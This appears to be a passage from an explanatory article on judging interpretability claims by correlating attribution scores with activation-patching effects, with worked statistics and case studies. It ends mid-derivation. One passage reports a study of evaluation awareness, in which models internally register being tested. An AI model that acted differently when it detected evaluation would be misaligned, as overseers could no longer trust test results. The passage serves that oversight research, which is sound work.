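# Correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects as evidence of mechanism in interpretability

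## Attribution scores, intervention effects and the correlations between them

Interpretability research studies how neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, turn inputs into outputs. Much of it tries to find which parts of a network matter for a given behaviour. An *attribution score* estimates how much a part contributes to an output. An *intervention effect* is the change in the output that researchers measure when they alter the part while the network runs. Measuring effects takes more compute than estimating scores, and usually too much to do for every part. Researchers therefore often measure the effects for some parts and report how well the scores match them, usually as a correlation coefficient or a scatter plot.

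Readers often take a high correlation as evidence that the researchers have found the mechanism behind the behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on what the researchers scored, what they changed, and what each point in the plot represents.

### Components and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately using many simple units called neurons. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Locate,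 Steer, and Improve*, that this additive structure lets researchers split a prediction into contributions from individual parts.

The *activation* of a part of the model is the set of numbers it produces on a given input. A *component* is any part that a researcher can score or change, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the activation at one token.

Single neurons are awkward units of study, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with *features*, directions in a model's activations that tend to be active for one kind of content. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of mostly zero entries and then rebuilds x from it:

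z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the W and b terms are numbers learned in training. Training penalises errors in rebuilding x and the total size of z, and the second penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. Each row of W_dec is a feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's activation. The list z is typically 16 to 128 times as long as x. A transcoder is similar but predicts an MLP's output from its input. Features also count as components.

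### Interventions and their effects

The standard intervention is *activation patching*, also called interchange intervention or causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains it with three runs of a model. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the clean run and lets the later layers recompute. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer.

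To put a number on this, researchers read a single score M from the output. A frequent choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Write a for the component's activation in the run that receives the change, and a + δ for the value the researcher puts in its place. The intervention effect is then

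Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Suppose the logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run, 1 in the patched run and 4 in the clean run. The effect of the patch is 3. Zhang and Nanda divide such effects by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, which is 6 here. The result, 0.5, means that the patch restores half of the lost preference for "Paris". Patching can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. A large effect then means that the patch destroys the preference.

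The other common interventions fit the same formula and differ only in δ. *Ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or a value from another input, the last of which is the same operation as patching. *Steering* adds a chosen direction v, scaled by a chosen strength α, to the activations.

| Intervention | New activation | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | a′, from another input | a′ − a |
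| Zero ablation | 0 | −a |
| Mean ablation | ā, the average over many inputs | ā − a |
| Steering | a + αv | αv |

The effect of an intervention depends on δ, the change it makes to the activation. A head can have a large effect under zero ablation but almost none under patching if its activation is nearly the same on both prompts. Some replacement values, including zero, may also put the model in a state that no real text would produce.

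### Attribution patching as a linear estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. With tens of thousands of components in a single layer, that soon becomes impractical. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that uses the gradient ∇M, the list of rates at which M changes as each number in the activation changes. *Attribution patching* multiplies those rates by the planned change and adds up the results:

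Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares it with the true effect in this form. For a component with two numbers in its activation, a gradient of (0.4, 0.1) and a change of (0.5, −1) give an estimate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The method saves computation because one backward pass yields the gradient for all components at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass are therefore enough to score every component on a pair of prompts, as *AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) explains.

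The estimate is exact only where M is linear in a. For example, if M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = 0.2, the true effect is 1.44 − 1 = 0.44. The gradient is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The 0.04 difference comes from the curvature of M.

The same shortcut works for other interventions. For zero ablation, δ is −a, so the estimate is −∇M · a, which is why "gradient times activation" is a common attribution score. Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual value. Some scores don't use gradients, such as the size of an activation or the weight an attention head puts on a word.

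### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely a set of points follows a straight line. For n components with scores x and effects y, whose means are x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 (all points on a falling line) through 0 (no linear trend) to 1 (all points on a rising line). The Spearman correlation ρ is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures how closely two orderings agree. Where no two values tie, it simplifies to

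ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks. The table below has invented values for six attention heads, in tenths of a logit.

| Head | Score x | Effect y | x − x̄ | y − ȳ | Product | Rank of x | Rank of y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| H2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
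| H4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| H5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| H6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sum | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 34 | | | 4 |

The scores and the effects both have a mean of 4. The squared deviations add up to 9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 25 = 40 for the scores and 4 + 9 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 16 = 34 for the effects. This gives r = 34 / √(40 × 34) = 34 / 36.9 = 0.92. For the ranks, ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. Head H6 alone contributes 20 of the 34 in the numerator of r, but ρ uses only its rank, which is sixth however far H6 lies from the other heads.

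Some papers report R² instead. For a straight-line fit with one predictor, R² is the square of r, here 0.85, and gives the share of the variation in the effects that the line accounts for.

### What one point stands for

Each point in the table is a component, but a point can be almost anything that has both a score and an effect. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed and colleagues plotted one point per *edge*, a connection that carries one component's output to another, and found R² = 0.27 (an r of about 0.52). In other plots, a point is a pair of features in which one feeds the other, a single token of a prompt, a whole prompt, or a concept whose score and effect are averages over many prompts.

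Computing the correlation within each head can give the opposite result from pooling all heads. Suppose that on three prompts, head A has scores of 1, 2 and 3 and effects of 3, 2 and 1, while head B has scores of 11, 12 and 13 and effects of 13, 12 and 11. Within each head, r is −1, because patching has the least effect on the prompts with the highest scores. Across all six points, r is 0.95, because head B's scores and effects are both much higher than head A's. The pooled correlation is good evidence that the score can distinguish important heads from unimportant ones, but the score is misleading about which prompts a given head matters on.

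Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, turn the comparison into two formal measures. They fix a set of components S and represent a behaviour B by a collection of prompts x. With a(S, x) for the attribution score and s(S, x) for the intervention effect, they define

- **intervention-effect agreement**: the correlation, Pearson or Spearman, between a(S, x) and s(S, x) across the prompts x;
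- **effect-size error**: the average of |a(S, x) − s(S, x)| across the same prompts.

Each point therefore represents one prompt. A plot of many heads on one prompt is a different test, though papers may describe both as agreement with interventions. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched output from the original, the reverse of M(a + δ) − M(a), so a perfect ∇M · δ score would have a correlation of −1 with their version of the effect.

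Attribution scores can correlate strongly with intervention effects and still misstate their size. If the six rows of the table are treated as six prompts for one head, with scores and effects under the same sign convention, the effect-size error is 1, because every score is off by exactly one unit. Doubling every score leaves r and ρ at 0.92 and 0.89 but raises the error to 4. The same problem occurred in practice for Syed and colleagues. The best-fit line in their plot had a slope of 0.531, so attribution patching made edges look about twice as important as they were, which no correlation coefficient would have shown. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) evaluates estimates by mean absolute error for each prompt, but averages over components, whereas Barez and colleagues average over prompts. When a score is not in the units of the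 output, as with an attention weight, the raw error is meaningless and only normalised or rank-based comparisons are possible.

### Correlation with an effect and correlation with behaviour

Two study designs produce very similar plots. In one, researchers change each component and plot the resulting intervention effects on the vertical axis. In the other, they leave the model's internals unchanged and plot its behaviour, such as how often it refuses a request or how confident its answer is, against a score across prompts.

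Observational and ablation designs can give very different results. In a toy model, two neurons u and w both copy an input number x, and the output is M = 3u, so w has no connection to the output. Across prompts, the activations of both neurons have a correlation of exactly 1 with the output, so a researcher using only the observational plot would rank them equally. Setting each neuron to zero in turn would show that only u affects the output.

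Observational studies often start from activation size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a method that looks for features involved in reasoning by ranking sparse autoencoder features by how strongly and how often they are active around words like "Wait" and "Therefore". They treat such rankings as a first screening because a later layer may cancel a highly active feature. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations. A probe can succeed by relying on information left over from earlier processing that the rest of the model never uses.

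Correlating gradient-based attribution scores with observed behaviour is still observational. The scores estimate influence, but many other factors also affect the behaviour.

In the interventional design, the interventions provide the causal evidence, with or without a correlation. If patching head H5 moves the logit difference by 0.6, the patch had that effect whatever H5's attribution score was. A correlation between scores and effects gives grounds for trusting the scores of unpatched components, but only to the extent that those components resemble the patched ones. A study that patches only the top-scoring heads has not tested whether low scores are reliable.

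### The attention debate

An earlier dispute concerned a comparison that fits neither design well. Before transformers became standard, many language systems used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, and researchers often presented the attention weights on the input words as an explanation of the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this by correlating the weights with two other importance measures, gradients and *leave-one-out*, which is the change in output after deleting a word. They used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, which is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. (The six heads above give (13 − 2)/15 = 0.73. τ tends to be lower than ρ on the same data.) On movie-review sentences the average τ was about 0.4 with gradients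 and 0.33 with leave-one-out, and on newsgroup posts it was between 0.05 and 0.14. Networks that only averaged their word vectors reached about 0.65 with gradients on the same posts. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights largely fail as explanations, but added that neither comparison measure was a ground truth. In a reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter used the name "consistency" for the underlying assumption that attention is a valid explanation only if it correlates with other measures.

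In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) rejected that assumption, which they called "agreement as evaluation". They compared attention and five newer attribution methods with one another. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, almost none of the methods agreed. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, but their average τ on movie-review sentences was 0.04 with DistilBERT and 0.81 with a recurrent network. If established methods disagree this much, a new method's disagreement with them isn't evidence against it. High agreement isn't evidence for it either, because two methods can share a flaw. Some of the strongest correlations in the study were between methods where one builds on the other's code.

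Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, extended the objection to tests that change the input. Many papers alter the words with the highest scores and measure how far the model's confidence drops. Ju and colleagues argued that such a test is itself an attribution method, with leave-one-out as its simplest case, so it measures how similar two methods are. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out came first with an average drop of 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg, which scores a word by averaging over likely substitutes. When the test replaced words with substitutes, Marg came first, by 0.391 to 0.378. The third method, HEDGE, came first in a padding test that Ju and colleagues tailored to it.

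The objection applies fully to correlations between attention and gradients, because nobody intervenes and neither ranking can validate the other. It is weaker for leave-one-out, because deleting a word is an intervention on the input and the resulting change in the model's output is measured. The reversals in the experiment by Ju and colleagues show that a score that predicts the effect of deleting a word may do worse at predicting the effect of replacing it. The same limit applies to scores for heads and features, where the researcher chooses whether to set activations to zero, replace them with an average or patch in activations from another input.

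### Prediction, reliance and mechanism

Researchers can cite a correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects to support three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest. A **prediction claim** is that the score predicts an intervention effect. A **reliance claim** is that the model relies on the component for the behaviour being studied. A **mechanism claim** is that the model computes its answer through the steps the researcher describes.

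Induction heads, a well-studied kind of attention head, give an example of each. A model with these heads tends to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. Barez and colleagues recount the explanation for a small two-layer model. A *previous-token head* in the first layer writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head uses that information to find C and raises the probability that C comes next.

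"The attribution score of this head is close to what we would measure by patching it" is a prediction claim. A high r across many heads is direct evidence for such claims, and Barez and colleagues accordingly list intervention-effect agreement under "attribution faithfulness", apart from the tests they group as "causal validity". "The model depends on this head to continue repeated sequences" is a reliance claim, which can be tested by ablating the head and measuring how well the model still continues such sequences. The other points in the scatter plot are barely relevant to it. The two-step explanation involving the trace of B is a mechanism claim.

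Even r = 1 would not settle whether the two-step explanation is correct, because M(a + δ) − M(a) and ∇M · δ both depend on how the head's activation affects the output, not on how the head computed that activation. A head that found C by a completely different rule, but wrote the same vector into the residual stream on both prompts, would have the same score and the same effect.

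## What Pearson and Spearman each reward and miss

The Pearson correlation depends most on the components that lie furthest from the average, while the Spearman correlation gives every place in the ranking the same weight. The two are usually close when the data are evenly spread, as they were for the six heads above (0.92 and 0.89). Attribution scores are rarely evenly spread, so one coefficient can be close to 1 while the other is close to 0.

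### A few large scores and many near zero

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B, a small language model, chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. It scores the model's components using attribution patching with integrated gradients. For patches from the clean run into the corrupted one, the middle half of the scores lay within 0.0003 of zero, but the positive tail reached about 1.2, roughly 4,000 times as far from zero. For patches in the opposite direction, the middle half lay within 0.00005 of zero.

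Small scores can still add up to a large share of the total attribution. On another set of prompts, no single component held more than 0.1% of the total, and the cumulative share grew slowly from the highest-ranked component to the lowest. A list of "top components" from such data has no natural cutoff.

An invented set of 100 components shows how a single large value affects the coefficients. For 99 of them, the scores and effects have mean 0 and variance 1 and are unrelated. The last component has a score of 50 and an effect of 50, which brings both overall means to 0.5. The numerator of r is then 2,500 − 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,475, and each sum of squares is 99 + 2,500 − 25 = 2,574, so

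r = 2,475 / 2,574 = 0.96

For ρ, the last component is merely first in both rankings. Suppose that a score correctly places the k most important of n components above all the others, but orders the components at random within each of the two groups. The average Spearman correlation is then

ρ = 3k(n − k) / (n² − 1)

With k = 1 and n = 100, this is 297/9,999, or 0.03.

Here r is high because the one component that matters did get an extreme score, but this isn't evidence that the other 99 scores are accurate. A researcher can show this by recomputing r without the extreme point, which lowers it to 0.

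Spearman can hide the opposite failure. Take 100 components that the score puts in perfect order, except that the most important one gets the lowest score. That component is 99 places out, and each of the others is one place out. The squared differences add up to 99² + 99 = 9,900, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 9,900) / (100 × 9,999) = 0.94

How much this matters depends on the size of the effect that the score missed. Suppose the other 99 components have effects from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, with scores equal to their effects, and the missed component has a score of 0. If its effect is 1.00, r and ρ are both 0.94 and the miss is minor. If its effect is 50, it accounts for half of the total effect, and r falls to −0.12 while ρ stays at 0.94. Patching the 20 top-scoring components would then capture 18% of the total effect, while the 20 components with the largest effects account for 67%. If a score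 is meant to find important components, the share of the total effect captured by its top-scoring components is a more direct test than either coefficient.

### Absolute values, logarithms and zeros

Taking absolute values before computing a correlation tests whether the size of the score predicts the size of the effect, regardless of sign. This can raise the correlation. Four components with scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3 and effects of 3, 1, −1 and −3 have r = −1, because each effect is the negative of its score. With absolute values, r is 1. It can also lower the correlation. Scores of −11, −10, 10 and 11 with effects of −10, −11, 11 and 10 have r = 0.995, because the signs match and the negative and positive clusters are far apart. With absolute values, r is −1, because within each cluster the larger score goes with the smaller effect.

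Taking absolute values is suitable for choosing which components to patch, but it removes the sign, which shows whether a component supports or suppresses a behaviour.

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest values. If every value is positive, this preserves their order and so leaves ρ unchanged, but it can change r a great deal. The following four components show the difference.

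| Component | Score | Effect | log₁₀ score | log₁₀ effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | −3 | −1 |
| C2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −2 | −2 |
| C3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | −1 | −3 |
| C4 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Pearson's r is 1.00 on the raw values, because C4 outweighs everything else, and 0.54 on the logarithms. Spearman's ρ is 0.20 in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.001 to 0.1 is as large as the step from 0.1 to 10. This is useful when the small effects are real, but when they are rounding errors, they get as much weight as real effects. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a researcher making a log-log plot must take absolute values, drop points or add a small constant.

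Dropping zeros matters most for pairs of features. A feature can't influence a feature in an earlier layer, so in a list of all ordered pairs, about half have zero predicted influence and zero measured effect. The architecture alone guarantees that these predictions are correct. If these pairs make up half the list, ρ averages 6/7, or 0.86, even when the score is unrelated to the effect among the remaining pairs. Removing pairs in which both values are zero makes the test harder and more informative. Removing pairs in which only one value is zero would make it easier, because those are the cases where the score predicted an effect that didn't occur or missed one that did.

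### Both coefficients in reward, image and robot models

A reward model is a language model that rates responses, and developers use its ratings to train chatbots. Its last step computes the rating as the dot product of the final activation and a fixed vector w. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the rating is exactly the sum of the contributions w · a from each layer output a. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) used these contributions as attribution scores and compared them with activation patching in two 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A full set of patches covered 64 components (the attention and MLP outputs of every layer) and took about half an hour on Skywork. Nadaf ran one set in each of three categories, using a single pair of preferred and non-preferred responses per category, and computed ρ on absolute values.

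| Category | ρ, Skywork | p-value, Skywork | ρ, ArmoRM | p-value, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | 0.0002 | −0.282 | 0.024 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.598 | 0.075 | 0.556 |

For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation for the same 64 components was 0.42, with a p-value of 0.0005 (the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the scores and effects were unrelated). Reported alone, Pearson's r would suggest highly significant agreement, while Spearman's ρ would suggest no clear relation. Nadaf attributes the difference to single extreme components.

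The overall result was so poor because the score w · a counts only what a component adds directly to the final sum. It leaves out what later layers do with the component's output, which is most of what a first-layer MLP contributes. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the MLPs of the last three layers had the highest scores (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the MLPs of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

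Nadaf explains the near-zero effects of the late MLPs by redundancy, where parallel paths compensate for the change. That can't be the full explanation for the last MLP, because only a normalisation step follows it. A component can also have a high score and a small patching effect if it contributes almost the same amount on both responses. The last MLP ranked among the top ten by attribution score for at least 192 of 200 response pairs in every model and category that Nadaf lists, so a stable ranking across inputs is not evidence that the scores predict patching effects.

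In an image generator, Pearson exceeded Spearman by a consistent margin. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which processes the written prompt and the image in two interacting streams. They built attribution graphs, which trace how earlier features feed into a chosen target feature, and tested 86 of them. In each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one in the original model and measured the change in the other 29, which gave 870 ordered pairs. They compared the absolute change with the influence the graph predicted, summed over all paths between the two features, and dropped pairs in which both values were below 10⁻¹².

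| Target feature | Graphs | Median r | Median ρ | Range of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image stream | 51 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Text stream | 35 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.73 |

The values of ρ for the image stream are close to the mean of 0.72 from an earlier, similar test on a language model. Mazur and colleagues explain the gap between r and ρ by the scatter in their plots. Pairs with a large predicted influence follow a line closely, and they largely determine r. Among pairs with a small or medium predicted influence, the measured effects can differ by a factor of ten or more at the same prediction, which lowers ρ but barely affects r. Text features had both wider scatter and a larger gap. The graphs are therefore more reliable for strong connections than for ranking the weaker ones.

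The two coefficients can also be close to each other within each model but differ widely between models. Vision-language-action models control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in two such models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. They corrupted the instructions, for example by replacing words with synonyms, reversing directions ("left" for "right") or deleting the text. They then patched the outputs of selected attention layers and measured how much the error in the predicted movement changed. Pearson's r was 0.946 and Spearman's ρ was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7, compared with 0.089 and 0.097 in π0.5.

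The strong result for GR00T N1.7 is therefore no reason to trust attribution patching in another model of the same type. Wulff and Cangelosi also take the high r as a sign that the method closely approximates the size of the effects, but r would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too small.

Reversed directions explain part of the failure in π0.5. In four layers, attribution patching gave estimates between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching showed clearly negative effects, the largest around −0.35. Taking absolute values would have hidden this sign error. When Wulff and Cangelosi left out the reversed directions, ρ rose to 0.251 but r only to 0.097. The order of the remaining estimates looked somewhat better, but their sizes were still wrong.

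### How the choice of points changes the result

The correlation also depends on which components researchers choose to patch. Suppose that each component's effect equals its score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. If s is the standard deviation of the scores in the plot, then

r = s / √(s² + 0.75²)

With s = 1, r is 0.80. If the researcher picks components with a wider range of scores, so that s = 2, r rises to 0.94. With a narrower range, so that s = 0.5, r falls to 0.55. The relation between score and effect is the same in all three cases.

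In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) chose a mixture of extreme and ordinary points. They gave two language models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, descriptions of difficult moral situations. In some prompts, the user also remarked that the person who wrote the description was in the wrong. Im and colleagues kept the model's response fixed and compared its next-token probabilities with and without the remark. They then trained a small network to close that gap by adding an edit to the residual stream at each token. They used integrated gradients to score each edit's share in closing the gap. To intervene, they set one edit to zero and reran the later layers.

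For each sequence they tested the five edits with the largest scores in absolute terms and five others at random. They computed ρ over these ten points and reported the median over sequences:

| Quantity correlated with the ablation effect | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients score | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP score | 0.18 | 0.16 |

By the earlier formula, ρ would average 3 × 5 × 5 / 99 = 0.76 if the five top edits all had larger effects than the five random ones and the order within each group were random. Both medians in the first row are lower than that. They support Im and colleagues' conclusion that edits with high scores tend to matter more than random edits, but they are not evidence that the score can order the high-scoring edits among themselves. A score that could only pick out the top five from a sequence of 1,000 edits would have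 a ρ of about 0.015 over the full sequence. Im and colleagues found lower correlations when they included every token in ten example responses per model. They suspect that noise has more influence there because most tokens have low scores.

The control was edit size, since a larger edit would likely have both a larger score and a larger effect. For DeepSeek, size alone reached a correlation of 0.53, so the gradients added 0.15. RelP, which modifies the rules for passing gradients back through the network, did worse than size alone, although this comparison is rough if each method selected its own top five.

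All these correlations concern edits that an extra network made, so Im and colleagues then tested the models' own activations. High scores had clustered on the question at the end of the prompt and on filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching the activations at both kinds of token closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across their comparisons, patching the chosen tokens closed roughly 2 to 8 times as much of the gap as patching the same number of random ones.

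Selecting only top-scoring points has the opposite effect, because it narrows the range. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. This gives far fewer active features than one set per token. The researchers built attribution graphs for 300 conversations with three kinds of autoencoder and tested the 40 highest-weighted edges in each graph, 36,000 interventions in total. Nearly all the effects had the predicted sign. Ordinary per-token features had the highest Spearman correlation, while a "nested" autoencoder that learns both turn-level and token-level features had the highest Pearson correlation, so which kind looks best depends on the coefficient. Turn-averaged features had lower correlations on both measures, and the correlations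 fell as conversations got longer.

Der and colleagues' intervention also differs from the one that the edge weights estimate. An edge weight includes the source feature's activation, but the intervention adds a vector of fixed length in the feature's direction. If two edges have the same gradient but source activations of 1 and 5, their weights differ by a factor of five, yet the intervention would change their targets by the same amount. The correlation could therefore be well below 1 even in a perfectly linear model, so a low value in this test is weak evidence against the gradients.

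### Confidence intervals and dependent points

A correlation over ten points is very imprecise. The usual way to find its margin of error is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With n independent points, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), so its 95% interval is z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). Converting the two ends back to correlations gives the interval for the correlation. This is also a reasonable approximation for ρ, though the interval is slightly too narrow. For ρ = 0.58 and n = 10, z is 0.66 and the margin is 1.96/√7 = 0.74. The interval for z runs from −0.08 to 1.40, which corresponds to correlations from −0.08 to 0.89.

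A single sequence with Gemma's median value could therefore reflect no relation or a very strong one. The median over many sequences is much more precise. The spread between sequences is harder to interpret, because sampling error alone would make it wide even if the true correlation were the same in every sequence.

The formula assumes that the points are independent, but in attribution data they often aren't. In the image-generator study, each feature is the source in 29 of the 870 pairs and the target in another 29. If a graph overstates one feature's influence, up to 29 points are too far to the right together. For ρ = 0.69, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.72 with 870 independent points but 0.44 to 0.84 with 30. The true uncertainty depends on how strongly the pairs are related, but the number of features is a safer guide than the number of pairs. Mazur and colleagues avoid the problem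 in their summary by computing one coefficient per graph and reporting the spread over graphs. However, the 86 graphs aren't a random sample because they come from the paper's own case studies.

The p-values in the reward-model study need similar caution. All 64 components belong to one network processing one pair of responses, and they are not independent because each layer's input depends on the output of earlier layers. Even if they were independent, a p-value of 0.0002 would apply only to that pair. Nadaf therefore treats the individual values as point estimates and relies on the general pattern across six combinations of model and category, none of which had a ρ above 0.125.

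For π0.5, the reported p-values correspond to 63 points, or 54 without the reversed directions. Removing those directions raises ρ from 0.097 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.34) to 0.251 (−0.02 to 0.49). The intervals overlap so much that the rise could be chance, and they are probably too narrow because the same layers appear under several kinds of corruption.

Resampling can account for dependence between data points if it keeps related points together. In a bootstrap, the researcher repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the correlation each time. Drawing whole features, layers or prompts, with all their points, gives wider and more realistic confidence intervals than drawing single points.

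### Relations that rise and fall

Both coefficients can be zero when two quantities are closely related. Suppose that a score takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that the effect is 1 for both −1 and 1 but 0 for a score of 0. The score determines the effect completely, yet r and ρ are both 0, because the effect falls and then rises again. *Mutual information* detects such relations. It compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

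I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is 0 only if the two quantities are independent. It is measured in *nats* when computed with the natural logarithm, and the example above has 0.64 nats. A low ρ with high mutual information suggests a relation that isn't monotone, while low values of both suggest little relation of any kind. Mutual information has no sign, so it can't replace a correlation.

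Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used both measures to study whether models that internally register a test also mention it. In six open models, they found a direction in the activations that separates prompts about talking to a real user from prompts about talking to an AI evaluator. They then generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, using the position of the model's activation along that direction as their score. Another language model rated from 0 to 3 how much awareness of being tested each response showed. The study was observational. Across all models and layers, ρ stayed below 0.19 in absolute value and mutual information stayed below 0.04 nats.

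These limits are less strict than they look, because the judge rated at least 93.9% of each model's responses 0, and these ties limit how high both ρ and mutual information can go. If a share p of the responses has a positive rating, and a score ranks all of them above the rest, ρ is only about √[3p(1 − p)]. This maximum is 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p was 6.1%, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where p was 0.17%. Mutual information can't exceed the information in the ratings, which is about 0.24 nats for Olmo3-32B and 0.014 nats for Nemotron3-49B. Mutual information for Nemotron3-49B was therefore certain to be below 0.04 nats, however good the score.

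A more useful comparison is with random directions in the same activations, which are subject to the same ties. Heidari and colleagues found that the highest mutual information in each model was within about 0.006 nats of the highest value for random directions. The highest ρ exceeded the random value only in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124). They found no sign of a strong relation that ρ had missed, though with so few positive ratings a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

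Heidari and colleagues nevertheless changed what four of the models wrote by steering them along this direction, which raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The correlation across ordinary prompts can therefore be near zero even when the intervention has a substantial effect, especially if the behaviour is rare and steering moves the activations further than the prompts do.

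## Binning: how averages turn a weak relation into a smooth curve

A correlation of 0.2 looks weak, and its scatter plot is close to a shapeless cloud. If a researcher groups the same points by score and plots the average effect of each group, the averages can form an almost straight line. The line represents the averages fairly, but a reader who sees only the line can badly overestimate how well a score predicts the effect of any one component.

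### How a binned plot works

Economists often use this kind of plot, which they call a binscatter. *On Binscatter* (Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual steps. Researchers sort the items by score and divide them into groups called bins, most often 10 or 20 with equal numbers of items. They then plot one dot per bin at the average effect of its items. Many also join the dots or add a fitted line.

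The table below does this for nine invented components with scores from 1 to 9.

| Bin | Scores | Effects | Mean score | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 1, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 11, 3, 4 | 8 | 6 |

The three dots lie exactly on a rising line, so the correlation of the binned means is 1. Across the nine individual components, r is 14/√(60 × 132) = 0.16, and the score accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the effects. The component with the lowest score has a larger effect than two of the three components in the top bin.

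A binned plot estimates the average effect at each score and discards the spread around that average. Cattaneo and colleagues show this with four simulated datasets that produce identical binned plots, even though the amount of scatter differs between datasets and, in some, also changes along the horizontal axis.

### The correlation of binned means

A short derivation shows how much averaging raises the correlation. Suppose that the relation is linear, and that the researcher rescales the scores x and effects y so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Each effect is then

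y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·e

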